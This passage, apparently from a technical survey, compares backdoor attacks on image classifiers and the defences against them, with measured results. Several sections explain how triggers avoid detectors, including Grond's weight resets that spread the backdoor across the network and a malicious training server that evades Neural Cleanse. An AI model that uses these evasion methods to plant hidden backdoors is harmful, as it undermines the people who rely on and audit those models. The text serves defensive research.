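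The measured results varied by network. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and accuracy lost is in percentage points:

| Network | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, SVHN | Success, GTSRB | Accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost, SVHN | Accuracy lost, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 60.8% | 8.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
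| Vision transformer | 99.6% | 95.5% | 70.8% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With the first two networks, a customer might notice the loss of accuracy. Success on traffic signs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points.

The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings. FeatureRE flagged all or nearly all models in some settings and none in others, whether or not they had a backdoor. These results only weakly support a claim about all possible detectors, and none of the three works by comparing a model with its original.

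The attacker avoids training the victim's model but still has to optimise a trigger against its feature layers. The trigger may change each pixel value by up to 24 of 255 brightness levels, compared with about one for LIRA. Choudhary and colleagues tested their triggers on the unedited models. In six of the nine settings, fewer than 3% of triggered images received the target label, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the attack's success in those settings. But for the small network on house numbers, the trigger alone produced the target label on 28.6% of images.

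### A second use for someone else's classifier

An attacker who can only query a model cannot make any of these edits. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) present what they call a backdoor attack for such an attacker. The attacker builds a wrapper that alters each picture before sending it to the victim's classifier, then reinterprets the answer. If the victim's digit classifier usually labels altered pictures of the letter A as "4" and those of B as "8", the attacker can use it to classify letters by reading "4" as A and "8" as B.

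The alteration is a mask that divides the picture into rectangles and changes each one, for instance by brightening it. The same mask goes on every picture. A genetic search, which imitates natural selection, looks for a good one:

1. The attacker generates 32 random masks.
2. They apply each mask to several hundred labelled pictures from each of the two groups they want to separate, and send the results to the classifier.
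3. They score each mask by the classifier's average confidence in the wanted answer for each group, with a small penalty for complicated masks.
4. They keep the best masks, combine and randomly change others, and repeat.

The score in step 3 is the length of the vector formed by the two averages. If this is ordinary Euclidean length, a mask that makes the classifier give the same answer for every input can score √(1² + 0²) = 1. A mask with an average confidence of 0.7 for both groups scores √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99. The search may therefore favour a useless mask over one that separates the groups fairly well.

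### Letters and faces

The first experiment used a network trained on MNIST digits with over 99% accuracy. The search tested masks on 400 As and 400 Bs at a time for up to 400 generations, so it made at most 32 × 800 × 400, or about 10.2 million, queries. With the best mask, the network gave the right answer for 97.9% of 1,000 other As and 95.0% of 1,000 other Bs, or 96.45% overall.

Cerreta and Costa do not report how the network classified the same letters without the mask. A handwritten A can look like a 4 and a B like an 8, so the network may have reached some of this accuracy without the attack.

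The second experiment used FalconsAI's filter for sexual and other explicit images, which labels a picture "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa searched for masks that would make its answers reveal something about a face. They used 8,000 photographs for each task, 7,000 of them for the search. The last column combines the three masks by a weighted vote:

| Property | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Three masks voting |
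|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73% | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 65% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Male or female | 66% | 66% | 64% | 69% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the filter's answers carry some information about all three properties. The paper's text gives 1,000 test faces, but the counts in its results add up to 500 for each run. With 500 faces, chance can move these percentages by about four points either way, so the benefit of voting is uncertain.

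Each search needed up to 25.6 million queries (32 × 800 × 1,000). It took about five hours because Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own computer, at roughly 1,400 pictures a second. The same search would take about 30 days through an online service at ten pictures a second, and the service might charge for every query or block the account.

An attacker with 7,000 labelled faces and a graphics card could also train their own classifier, which would very probably beat 66% at telling men from women. The wrapper makes more sense for someone who wants to use another company's computers or shift the blame to that company, two motives that Cerreta and Costa mention.

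### Which steps need more than queries

Cerreta and Costa state that their attacker can only submit inputs and check outputs, but one step of the search needs more access. It uses saliency maps, which show how much each pixel influences the classifier's answer, to decide which parts of a mask to change most often. The method they cite for making these maps calculates gradients through the network, which requires access to its parameters.

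The attacker could probably find a substitute for the gradient-based maps. They could cover parts of a picture and see how the model's answer changes, or compute the maps on a surrogate model. They could also skip the maps, since the search gives every region some chance of changing. Cerreta and Costa report no run without the gradient-based maps, so it is unknown how many queries the attack would need if it used queries alone.

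The search also needs confidence scores. The paper describes the digit classifier as returning only labels, yet the formula for scoring masks uses the classifier's confidence in the labels 4 and 8. With labels alone, an attacker could count how often each mask gave the wanted answer, but each query would provide less information. The experiments therefore support the weaker claim that the attack can work without changing the model or its training data.

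### Is an unplanted weakness a backdoor?

Cerreta and Costa acknowledge that they install nothing, but argue that their mask "activates" a second function that the model learned by accident. This view has some merit because the filter's operator faces hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody alters the input in a particular way, as with a planted backdoor.

However, a backdoored model differs from a clean one. Huynh and colleagues tested COMBAT for this difference by trying the same trigger on models trained with and without poisoned data. Cerreta and Costa attack a clean model, so there is no backdoored model to compare it with. If this weakness counted as a backdoor, every model that can be fooled would have one.

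The harm is also different. A backdoor in a face-recognition lock works because the lock acts on a false answer. Here, the attacker reads a second meaning into the filter's answers, which don't mislead anyone.

Adversarial examples are the nearest match in one respect, because they also exploit an untouched model. But their usual aim is a wrong answer, whereas the mask is useful only if the answers are right about something else. This makes the attack a form of adversarial reprogramming, which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, define by the condition

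h_out(f(h_in(x))) = g(x)

The attacker wants to compute a function g, such as counting the squares in a picture, and has access to a classifier f trained for another task. The function h_in converts the attacker's picture into an input for f, and h_out converts f's output into an answer for g. Elsayed and colleagues placed small pictures of squares inside a learned border and fed them to networks trained to name objects. The label "white shark" meant three squares, and "ostrich" meant ten. Each of six networks counted correctly at least 97.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10 images, the same approach reached only 59% to 69% accuracy.

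Elsayed and colleagues write that h_in and h_out could be any consistent transformation that makes the model perform the new task. Cerreta and Costa's mask is an h_in, and their new reading of the labels is an h_out.

Cerreta and Costa give three reasons for treating their attack as separate from reprogramming. One is that reprogramming typically needs the model's parameters or gradients, while their attack needs only queries. Elsayed and colleagues used the parameters, but *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020) reprogrammed image classifiers using only their inputs and outputs. Tsai, Chen and Ho changed the added pattern slightly in a random direction and measured the effect on the loss. If a step of 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.79, the slope in that direction is −1, and averaging over several directions gives a rough gradient.

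Tsai and colleagues used this method to make two commercial image services, from Clarifai and Microsoft, classify brain-scan data as autistic or not, for less than $24 in total. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) also includes a query-only version, which rewards changes to the input that lead to correct predictions. However, *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes query-only reprogramming as unstable and expensive, with many calls to the service and uncertain gains.

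The second reason is that their masks are simple and exploit an existing bias, while reprogramming uses the network's general capacity. The masks are simpler than a learned border, but the experiments do not establish that a bias explains the results. An argument from Elsayed and colleagues suggests a way to test this. In a linear model, adding a fixed pattern to every input only adds a constant to the score, so it cannot change how the model processes the rest of the input.

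Suppose the explicit-image filter scores faces from one group at 0.02 and faces from another at 0.04, both far below its threshold for "nsfw". A mask that raises all scores could push only the second group over that threshold. But an attacker who can see the scores could separate the groups without a mask, by applying a cutoff of 0.03 to the scores of unaltered photographs. If this worked as well as the mask, it would support the claim about bias and make the mask unnecessary. If it did much worse, the mask would be changing how the filter processes faces, as reprogramming does. Cerreta and Costa do not report this comparison.

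They report that in 12 runs, every mask linked white faces to "nsfw", and suggest that this may reflect a bias in the filter's training data. However, their scoring formula assigns one group to "normal" and the other to "nsfw" before the search starts. Unless they varied that assignment between runs, the masks may agree only because of it.

Their third reason is that cleaning up inputs would disrupt reprogramming but leave the bias in place. This claim depends on the same unproven explanation, and even if it is true, needing a different defence would not make reprogramming a backdoor.

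### Did earlier attacks need control of training?

Cerreta and Costa write that the vast majority of earlier backdoor attacks require, "at minimum, control over the training pipeline", but data poisoning does not require control in the usual sense of the word. The insider that Chen and colleagues described in 2017, for example, could only add a few photographs to the training data. Someone who posts poisoned text on a website has even less control, and may never learn whether a developer collected it.

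The statement holds for these attackers only if supplying data counts as control. Cerreta and Costa seem to count it, since they say an attacker who poisons the data for a hosted training service has "effective control" of the pipeline. But this definition puts someone who contributes 20 pictures in the same category as someone who chooses the loss function and can train a trigger generator against the victim's model.

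Even this broad meaning leaves out weight editing. Hong and colleagues' attacker can download a finished model and plant a backdoor by editing its weights, without having supplied data or taken part in training. Cerreta and Costa list direct changes to weights as one way to install a backdoor, which conflicts with their statement about training.

In their conclusion, they claim more narrowly that theirs is the first backdoor attack to need neither training data nor model parameters. Leaving aside the saliency maps, this is true only if their attack counts as a backdoor and the query-only reprogramming of 2020 does not. Both attacks repurpose a model that nobody has tampered with, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be called a backdoor.

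## What the triggers cost and how well they hide, measured alike

Most of the results so far come from each attack's designers, who chose their own datasets, hardware and competing attacks. A few studies have timed or measured several attacks under the same conditions. They let us compare how much computing, poisoned data and human work an elaborate trigger requires, and how much better hidden it is.

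### Computing time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, timed several methods on one server with an A100 graphics processor. They measured how long each method takes to make a trigger, shown below, and to add it to an image, but not how long the backdoored model takes to train. Their own trigger is a random pattern that raises or lowers colour values across most of the picture by a small fixed amount. Trojaned NN searches for a patch that strongly excites chosen neurons in a trained network, and RobNet is a later variant that can use several patches:

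| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Belgian traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 0.01 s | 0.016 s | 0.99 s |
| Trojaned NN, one neuron | 4 s | 295 s | 1,056 s |
| RobNet, one trigger | 4 s | 255 s | 2,413 s |
| RobNet, three triggers | 12 s | 1,011 s | 4,464 s |
| UAT | 47 s | 147 s | 30 s |
| AdvGAN | 264 s | 512 s | 486 s |

The slowest entry took about 74 minutes. UAT and AdvGAN are adversarial-example methods. UAT computes one perturbation for all images, and AdvGAN trains a network to generate perturbations.

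The comparison does not include WaNet, the input-aware attack or LIRA. WaNet's warp starts from 32 random numbers, so it should take about as little time to make as the random pattern. The DSA paper later reported a time of 152 minutes for LIRA's generator.

Clean-label attacks can take much longer. *Checkerboard* reports that attacks using a surrogate model or optimisation generally took between about 17 minutes and 28 hours. COMBAT took at least 28 hours on a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The checkerboard pattern, which is computed from a formula, took less than a tenth of a second on every dataset.

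*Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) attacks systems that answer questions about pictures. On a single graphics card, optimising one trigger patch took under an hour for one image-recognition component and five to six hours for another. The paper describes this as well within the means of an attacker hired for their computing power.

*FTA* (2023) measures how much time an attack adds to ordinary training in federated learning, where many devices each train a shared model on their own data. A malicious device that also trained a small trigger generator took less than 30% longer.

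The computing required therefore does little to stop an attacker. Someone who already trains networks for customers can easily spare a day on one machine, and an outsider could probably manage it too. The time adds up, though, if the attacker has to repeat the process to find settings that work.

The slower methods were not more effective in Wang and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, RobNet with three triggers succeeded 58.9% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 8.8 points, while the random pattern succeeded 92% to 96% of the time and lowered it by at most 2.4 points. But RobNet also cut the model's accuracy on traffic signs by nearly half, which suggests that Wang and colleagues did not get it working as its designers intended. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about optimised triggers in general.

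They also explain why such a cheap trigger can be faint. Suppose the pattern changes M colour values by m brightness levels each. A simple detector multiplies the picture by the pattern, value by value, and adds up the results. The trigger contributes M·m² to the total, while the picture itself contributes a random amount of typical size m·√(M·C), where C is the average squared colour value. The trigger therefore stands out by a factor of

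m · √(M ÷ C)

If colour values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, C is 21,675. Changing a 32×32 colour image (3,072 values) by four levels throughout gives a factor of 1.5. The same change in a 224×224 photograph (150,528 values) gives 10.5, so the attacker could use a much fainter pattern. The calculation assumes that pixels vary independently, but neighbouring pixels don't. It gave a minimum of 0.12 levels for the traffic signs, while the experiments used 3 by default.

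### Poisoned images

The broadest comparison of data needs comes from Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Their main results are for a ResNet-18, with further tests on a VGG16 and a small vision transformer. Besides BadNets, blending and WaNet, they included these attacks:

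- BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the picture.
- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend use weakened triggers in training and give some triggered images their correct labels, so that the model separates triggered and clean images less sharply.
- Narcissus optimises noise on a surrogate model and adds it to correctly labelled images of the target class.
- Grond also adds optimised noise to correctly labelled images, but its attacker controls training as well.
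- DFST uses a style filter over the whole picture and also requires control of training.
- DFBA edits one channel in each layer of a finished model and needs no training data. A channel is the output of one of the network's image filters.

They ran each attack that poisons data at two rates. At the lower rate, normally 0.3%, attack success was as follows:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
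|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blending | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| WaNet | 95.3% (2% poisoned) | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 69.5% (2% poisoned) | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| DFST | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | 33.1% | 99.0% | 13.6% |
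| Grond | 76.6% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 1.8% |

On CIFAR-10, BadNets needed 150 poisoned images for a perfect score. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training images, or 1,000, for WaNet and BppAttack because, they say, models have difficulty learning such faint triggers at low rates. Adding noise images at the original ratio would bring WaNet's total to 3,000.

The CIFAR-100 results make that explanation less certain. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, yet WaNet reached 91.7% on it at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Tajalli and colleagues do not report a CIFAR-10 result at that rate.

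WaNet's poisoning rate also understates how many different images it poisons. In this study, WaNet, BppAttack and DFST poisoned images batch by batch during training. If each of the 200 passes through the data picks a new 0.3% at random, the chance that a given image is never poisoned is 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Roughly 22,600 of the 50,000 images would then be poisoned at least once. A BadNets attacker who supplies 150 altered files gets only those 150, so the gap in data needs is wider than the table shows.

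WaNet also reduced clean accuracy more than most of the other attacks. At the lower poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell from 73.3% to 66.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.7% to 79.1% on Imagenette. BadNets caused no loss on either dataset.

Imagenette has about 9,500 training images, so a 0.3% poisoning rate is around 28 images. The low scores in the last column may be due as much to that small number as to the larger images. But adding more poison does not always help. Adap-Patch's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 30.1% when the rate rose from 0.3% to 5%.

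With even less poison, many of the elaborate clean-label attacks fail. In *Checkerboard*'s tests with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, COMBAT succeeded 6.1% of the time, the hybrid trigger 7.0% and Narcissus 0.5%, compared with 95.7% for the checkerboard. With a single poisoned image, the checkerboard succeeded 74.4% of the time. However, the other attacks were designed for higher poisoning rates, and the comparison comes from the checkerboard's own designers. The checkerboard also did much worse on a small vision transformer, succeeding 35.8% of the time with 20 images.

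### Human effort

No published study seems to have measured how much human work each attack requires. The table below is a rough estimate, not a measurement. It counts the networks an attacker has to train besides the one that carries the backdoor, and the numerical settings that belong to the attack. It leaves out ordinary training choices, such as the classifier's learning rate:

| Attack | Extra networks | Settings |
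|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0 | 3 |
| BadNets | 0 | 4 |
| Random pattern | 0 | 5 |
| WaNet | 0 | 7 |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 5 |
| Grond | 1 | 4 |
| LIRA | 1 | 7 |
| Input-aware | 1 or 2 | 6 |
| COMBAT | 3 | at least 4 |

Another person could reasonably count the settings differently, so gaps of one or two mean nothing. The number of extra networks is more informative because each one can fail to train, and some, like Salem and colleagues' trigger generator, have to train jointly with the target model.

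The count treats all settings alike, though some hardly matter. Souri and colleagues found that Sleeper Agent works with randomly selected patches, so the attacker doesn't need to design one. WaNet's warping strength, in contrast, has to suit the image size, as its failure on larger ImageNet photographs showed.

Public code spares later users much of this work. Tajalli and colleagues ran all ten attacks from official repositories or BackdoorBench with only minor fixes, though they had to port one attack. The first designer therefore puts in most of the human effort, and later attackers mainly have to adapt the settings to their own data.

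### Where a trigger leaves traces

A footprint is a measurable difference that a backdoor leaves behind. Tajalli and colleagues looked for footprints in three places:

- In the image, they compared each picture with its triggered version.
- In the features, they checked whether triggered images form a separate group inside the model.
- In the parameters, they looked for channels that react unusually strongly to the trigger or could have an unusually large effect on later layers.

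Even within the image, which trigger counts as smaller depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, with colour values from 0 to 1, the BadNets patch changed the picture by 13.2 in total, compared with 46.5 for WaNet's warp, which alters many more pixels. But the patch alters its few pixels much more strongly, so its largest single change averaged 0.81, compared with 0.17 for WaNet.

How well a trigger hides also depends on which images someone inspects. Narcissus changed colour values by up to 16 of 255 levels in the training images and up to 48 in the images sent to the finished model, so its trigger would look much fainter in the training data than in the model's inputs.

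To combine the measures, Tajalli and colleagues ranked the attacks within each dataset, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. The table gives their verdict on each family, followed by the average rank of each attack in the order named:

| Family | Image | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blend (BadNets, blending) | low to mixed (0.37, 0.62) | high (0.70, 0.59) | high (0.69, 0.45) |
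| Imperceptible (WaNet, BppAttack) | low (0.31, 0.15) | mixed (0.56, 0.67) | mixed to high (0.69, 0.70) |
| Adaptive (Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend) | mixed (0.57, 0.69) | low (0.23, 0.34) | mixed (0.52, 0.40) |
| Clean-label (Narcissus, Grond) | high (0.89, 0.42) | low to mixed (0.37, 0.33) | low (0.38, 0.19) |
| Supply-chain (DFST, DFBA) | mixed (0.86, 0.27) | high (0.87, 1.00) | mixed to high (0.52, 0.91) |

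No attack had the smallest footprint in all three places. WaNet's trigger is harder to see than BadNets', but its parameter footprint was just as large. The family labels are only a rough guide, since the "mixed" label for supply-chain attacks covers both one of the most visible triggers and one of the least visible.

The results in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* suggest that a small footprint in the image does not predict a small one elsewhere. They give weaker support to the stronger claim its title could imply, that hiding a trigger in the image makes it more conspicuous inside the model. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the average rank correlation between image and parameter measures was −0.24, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Its 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero.

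One pair of measures, total pixel change and a new parameter measure that Tajalli and colleagues call TUP, did have a clear negative correlation. Part of this correlation may come from how TUP is defined. It divides the backdoored model's response to the trigger by a clean model's response, and a larger pixel change will usually increase the clean model's response too, which lowers TUP.

The choice of measure can also hide an obvious footprint. DFBA puts its whole backdoor into one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, it scored 17.8 on the measure based on the most extreme channel, compared with 6.1 for a clean model. On TUP, which averages over all the channels in the last convolutional layer, DFBA scored 10.2, lower than BadNets at 16.2.

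The ten attacks ranked did not include LIRA or the input-aware attack. The feature rankings for ResNet-18 and VGG16 were similar, but those for the transformer differed considerably. WaNet succeeded only 22% of the time on the transformer, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why a faint trigger can stand out inside the model

In the parameter-space study mentioned in the LIRA section, Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. They suggest that a trigger that changes few pixels needs more influential features to have the same effect on the model's answer.

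Suppose the score for "airplane" has to rise by 20 to change the model's answer. If a visible patch shifts the input to some channel by 10, the network only has to double that shift. If a faint warp shifts the same input by only 1, the network has to multiply the shift by 20. Training would then produce a few channels unusually sensitive to the trigger, which a defender could find and remove.

They measured this sensitivity as the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to clean images, and Tajalli and colleagues used the same measure. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues found values of 3.9 for BadNets, 10.7 for WaNet and 8.5 for BppAttack. On Imagenette, the values were 15.3, 64.0 and 59.2. On both datasets, the models reacted more strongly to WaNet and BppAttack, the fainter triggers, than to BadNets.

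Defences that remove or adjust suspicious neurons also had more effect on some of the supposedly invisible attacks. Xu and Koffas report these success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over four defences that prune neurons and five that retrain the model:

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blending | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
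| Input-aware | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

The explanation does not fit all of these results. Xu and Koffas count the input-aware trigger as invisible, but it is easy to see, and its backdoor was still among the easiest to remove. Another possible reason is that both WaNet and the input-aware attack train the model to ignore incorrect triggers, such as a roughened warp or a trigger made for another image. That training may produce channels that specialise in recognising the exact trigger, whether or not people can see it.

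The order also changed with the dataset. On 200 ImageNet classes, with a different architecture, the average success rate after three defences was 49.2% for WaNet and 31.0% for BadNets. So a trigger that is invisible in the image can stand out in the model's parameters, but neither study shows that this always happens or that the trigger's faintness causes it.

### When failure looks like stealth

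If a model never learns the backdoor, adding the trigger hardly changes the model's features, and no channel becomes especially sensitive to the trigger. The failed attack therefore gets excellent scores on measures of stealth.

BppAttack on Imagenette is a clear example:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Distance between clean and triggered features | Channel sensitivity to the trigger |
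|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

At the lower rate, the footprints almost disappeared because almost no backdoor had formed. WaNet showed the same pattern across training runs. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% depending on the random seed, and the two weaker runs had smaller footprints. A single run of WaNet can therefore be a misleading measure of both its strength and its stealth.

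To check whether failures had distorted their main results, Tajalli and colleagues excluded the 25 of 76 combinations with a success rate below 80%. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters.

Adap-Patch and Grond had only one remaining result each, so Tajalli and colleagues trained both attacks 14 more times in those settings. In every run, the attack had a smaller footprint than any of 28 models with other backdoors by two of the relevant measures. By a third measure, each attack's results overlapped with those of the comparison models.

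Hiding inside the model still seems to lower an attack's success rate. Attacks with success rates near 100% left larger traces in the features and parameters than the stealthiest attacks, which succeeded less often. By contrast, BppAttack and DFBA made only small changes to the image and succeeded nearly every time.

### Spreading the backdoor across the network

Xu and Koffas designed Grond to avoid leaving a few conspicuous channels. Its attacker controls training, as in LIRA, but poisons only correctly labelled images of the target class. The attack has two parts:

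1. The attacker trains a surrogate on clean data and uses it to compute one faint noise pattern that pushes any image towards the target class.
2. After each pass through the training data, the attacker looks for channels whose weights could amplify a change unusually strongly, and resets those weights to the average for their layer.

The second part works like a defence that the attacker applies during training. The model has to relearn the backdoor after every reset, and gradually spreads it over many channels. On InceptionNeXt, a newer architecture, attack success after one retraining defence was 92.0% with this step and 2.4% without it.

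Xu and Koffas describe the result as comprehensive stealthiness. Tajalli and colleagues' measurements support this best for the parameters, where Grond's average rank was 0.19. Part of that advantage comes from Grond's design, because one of the later study's measures is the bound on amplification that Grond reduces during training. Two of Grond's designers also worked on that study, so it is not an independent check.

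Grond's changes to the image were close to the middle of the range in size, with an average rank of 0.42, and larger than WaNet's. Grond was also less reliable than simpler attacks. With 5% of Imagenette poisoned, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, while BadNets, which needs neither a surrogate nor control of training, reached 100%.

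## How the attacker's access decides which defences can work

Grond's attacker runs the training, so the customer never sees the poisoned images and cannot use defences that filter the training data or change how the network learns.

For this reason, Nguyen and Tran left defences that act during training out of the WaNet experiments, as they had for the input-aware attack. In that earlier paper, they call total control of training the "standard threat model". Their choice is consistent, but Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP all work without the training set, so evading them does not show that a trigger would escape a victim who could examine the poisoned images.

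Defence papers often exclude attacks that need control of training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* does so, and proposes a defence for people who train on third-party data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, observe that few defences address outsourced training, although *BadNets* described the problem in 2017. An attack's success rate in one paper may therefore not be comparable with a defence's results in another, because the two papers may assume that the attacker has different access to training.

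### When somebody else runs the training

Jia and colleagues consider a client who outsources training to a cloud server and specifies every setting. Filtering the images would not help, because a malicious server can train on different ones. Training methods with a mathematical guarantee against poisoning would not help either, because the client cannot make the server use them.

The client can still inspect the returned model, but the server can train it in a way that makes the backdoor harder to detect. When the server trained more gently on triggered images, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models, even though their triggers were the kind of patch it was designed to find.

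The alternative that Jia and colleagues propose, RTTD (replicate training to detect), requires servers from several companies:

1. The client divides the training into short stretches. A main server completes them in order and returns the model after each one.
2. For some stretches, the client sends the same starting model and instructions to all the other servers as well.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
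4. Models from honest servers should differ only by chance, for instance because they saw the images in a different order, so the distances between them form a tight cluster. A statistical test checks whether the main server's model fits into that cluster.

The distance measure, Zest, covers up parts of some reference images and records how each model's outputs change. The client then compares the resulting lists of numbers, one per model, which show which parts of the images influenced each model. Comparing the parameters directly was less reliable, because a malicious server could change the model's behaviour while staying close to the starting parameters.

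The main test used eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different backdoor, including WaNet and the Wasserstein backdoor. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, 28 of which pair two honest servers, so the client looks for the 28 neighbouring distances with the smallest spread. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's summary gives this figure as the share of malicious servers identified, but in the detailed results RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers, and its one mistake was flagging an honest server.

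If training takes T steps and the client repeats m stretches of k steps on n servers, the method adds m·k·(n − 1) training steps. If an attacker could plant a backdoor in a single step, the chance that the client repeats the stretch containing that step is m·k ÷ T. The CIFAR-10 training had 45 stretches. Repeating five of them on eight servers would add 78% of a full training run (5 × 7 ÷ 45) and give an 11% chance of catching that attacker (5 ÷ 45).

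Real backdoors probably need more than one step, because a network tends to forget a trigger it no longer sees. Suppose the attacker has to tamper with 15 of the 45 stretches. The chance that five random checks miss all 15 is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (45 × 44 × 43 × 42 × 41) ≈ 0.12

so the same spending would catch the attacker about 88% of the time.

RTTD also depends on finding enough honest servers, and the statistical test needs about six. With five servers in total, a simpler rule worked, but Jia and colleagues call its threshold arbitrary. With only three companies, they sent each the same job five times, which worked when one company was malicious but would often fail if there were as many malicious companies as honest ones.

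RTTD detects any departure from the instructions, so an alarm does not prove that there is a backdoor. Models with the Wasserstein backdoor stayed far from the honest ones even when the trigger worked no better than chance. A software fault on the server might also raise an alarm.

Zest works only for classifiers. RTTD correctly judged five servers that were fine-tuning a text classifier, but Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text. Cryptographic methods could prove that a server followed its instructions, but Jia and colleagues consider that these require too much computation for deep learning at present. None of this helps someone who downloads a finished model, because that person has no training set or instructions to send to another server.

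### When the victim runs the training

A defender who trains the model can look for the poisoned images directly. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker only contributes data, while the defender controls training and has 30 trusted images of each class.

The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data, even though the classifier may learn the backdoor, and uses it to compute the features of every image. For an image labelled "airplane", SCR finds the mixture of trusted airplane features closest to the image's own features and subtracts it. The residual is the part of the image's features that the trusted airplanes can't account for.

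Suppose there are only two features. Two trusted airplane images lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a suspect image lies at (1, 3). The closest mixture of the trusted images is 75% of the first and 25% of the second, which gives (1, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 3).

An unusual but genuine airplane can also have a large residual. SCR therefore looks for classes in which many residuals point the same way, as they would if the images shared a trigger. In classes where this common shift is much stronger than elsewhere, it flags images that lie further along the common direction than expected from the trusted images.

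Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks that can work by poisoning data alone. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 98.2% | 1.0% |
| WaNet | 5%, plus 10% noise images | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Steganographic trigger | 5% | 100% | 1.4% |
| COMBAT | 5% | 99.96% | 0.7% |
| Average of all twelve | | 99.7% | 2.0% |

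Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the average attack success rate to below 1% on all three datasets. Removing the same number of images at random from each class left it at about 60% or higher. WaNet and the steganographic trigger are hard for people to see, and COMBAT keeps every label correct, but neither property hid the poisoned images from a defender who had the training set.

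Although SCR's false-alarm percentages are small, it can remove about as many clean images as poisoned ones. In the BadNets test, it caught about 491 of 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 505 clean ones. The wrongly removed images come mainly from the attacked class, because SCR leaves alone classes without a strong common shift. After retraining on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on that class was 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images. SCR removed nothing from datasets with no poison.

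The method also assumes a single target label. An all-to-all backdoor could shift every class, so that none would stand out. The trusted images may also be hard to get, since 30 per class means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The smallest attack in the main tests used 50 poisoned images, so those tests don't show how well SCR would work against attacks that need only 20.

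The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* changes the training and needs no trusted images. It adds a short side branch from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. The side branch learns the trigger first because a trigger is usually easier to learn than an image feature such as the shape of an airplane. Extra loss terms then push the two branches to give different answers, which keeps the backdoor out of the main network. After training, the victim deletes the side branch.

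With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this defence cut WaNet's success rate from 92.3% to 1.3% and that of the input-aware trigger from 85.0% to 1.1%. WaNet's clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the paper treats both attacks as data poisoned before training begins, which removes the input-aware trigger's main advantage, a generator trained together with the classifier. An attacker who runs the training would leave out the side branch.

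### Access limits the poisoning rate

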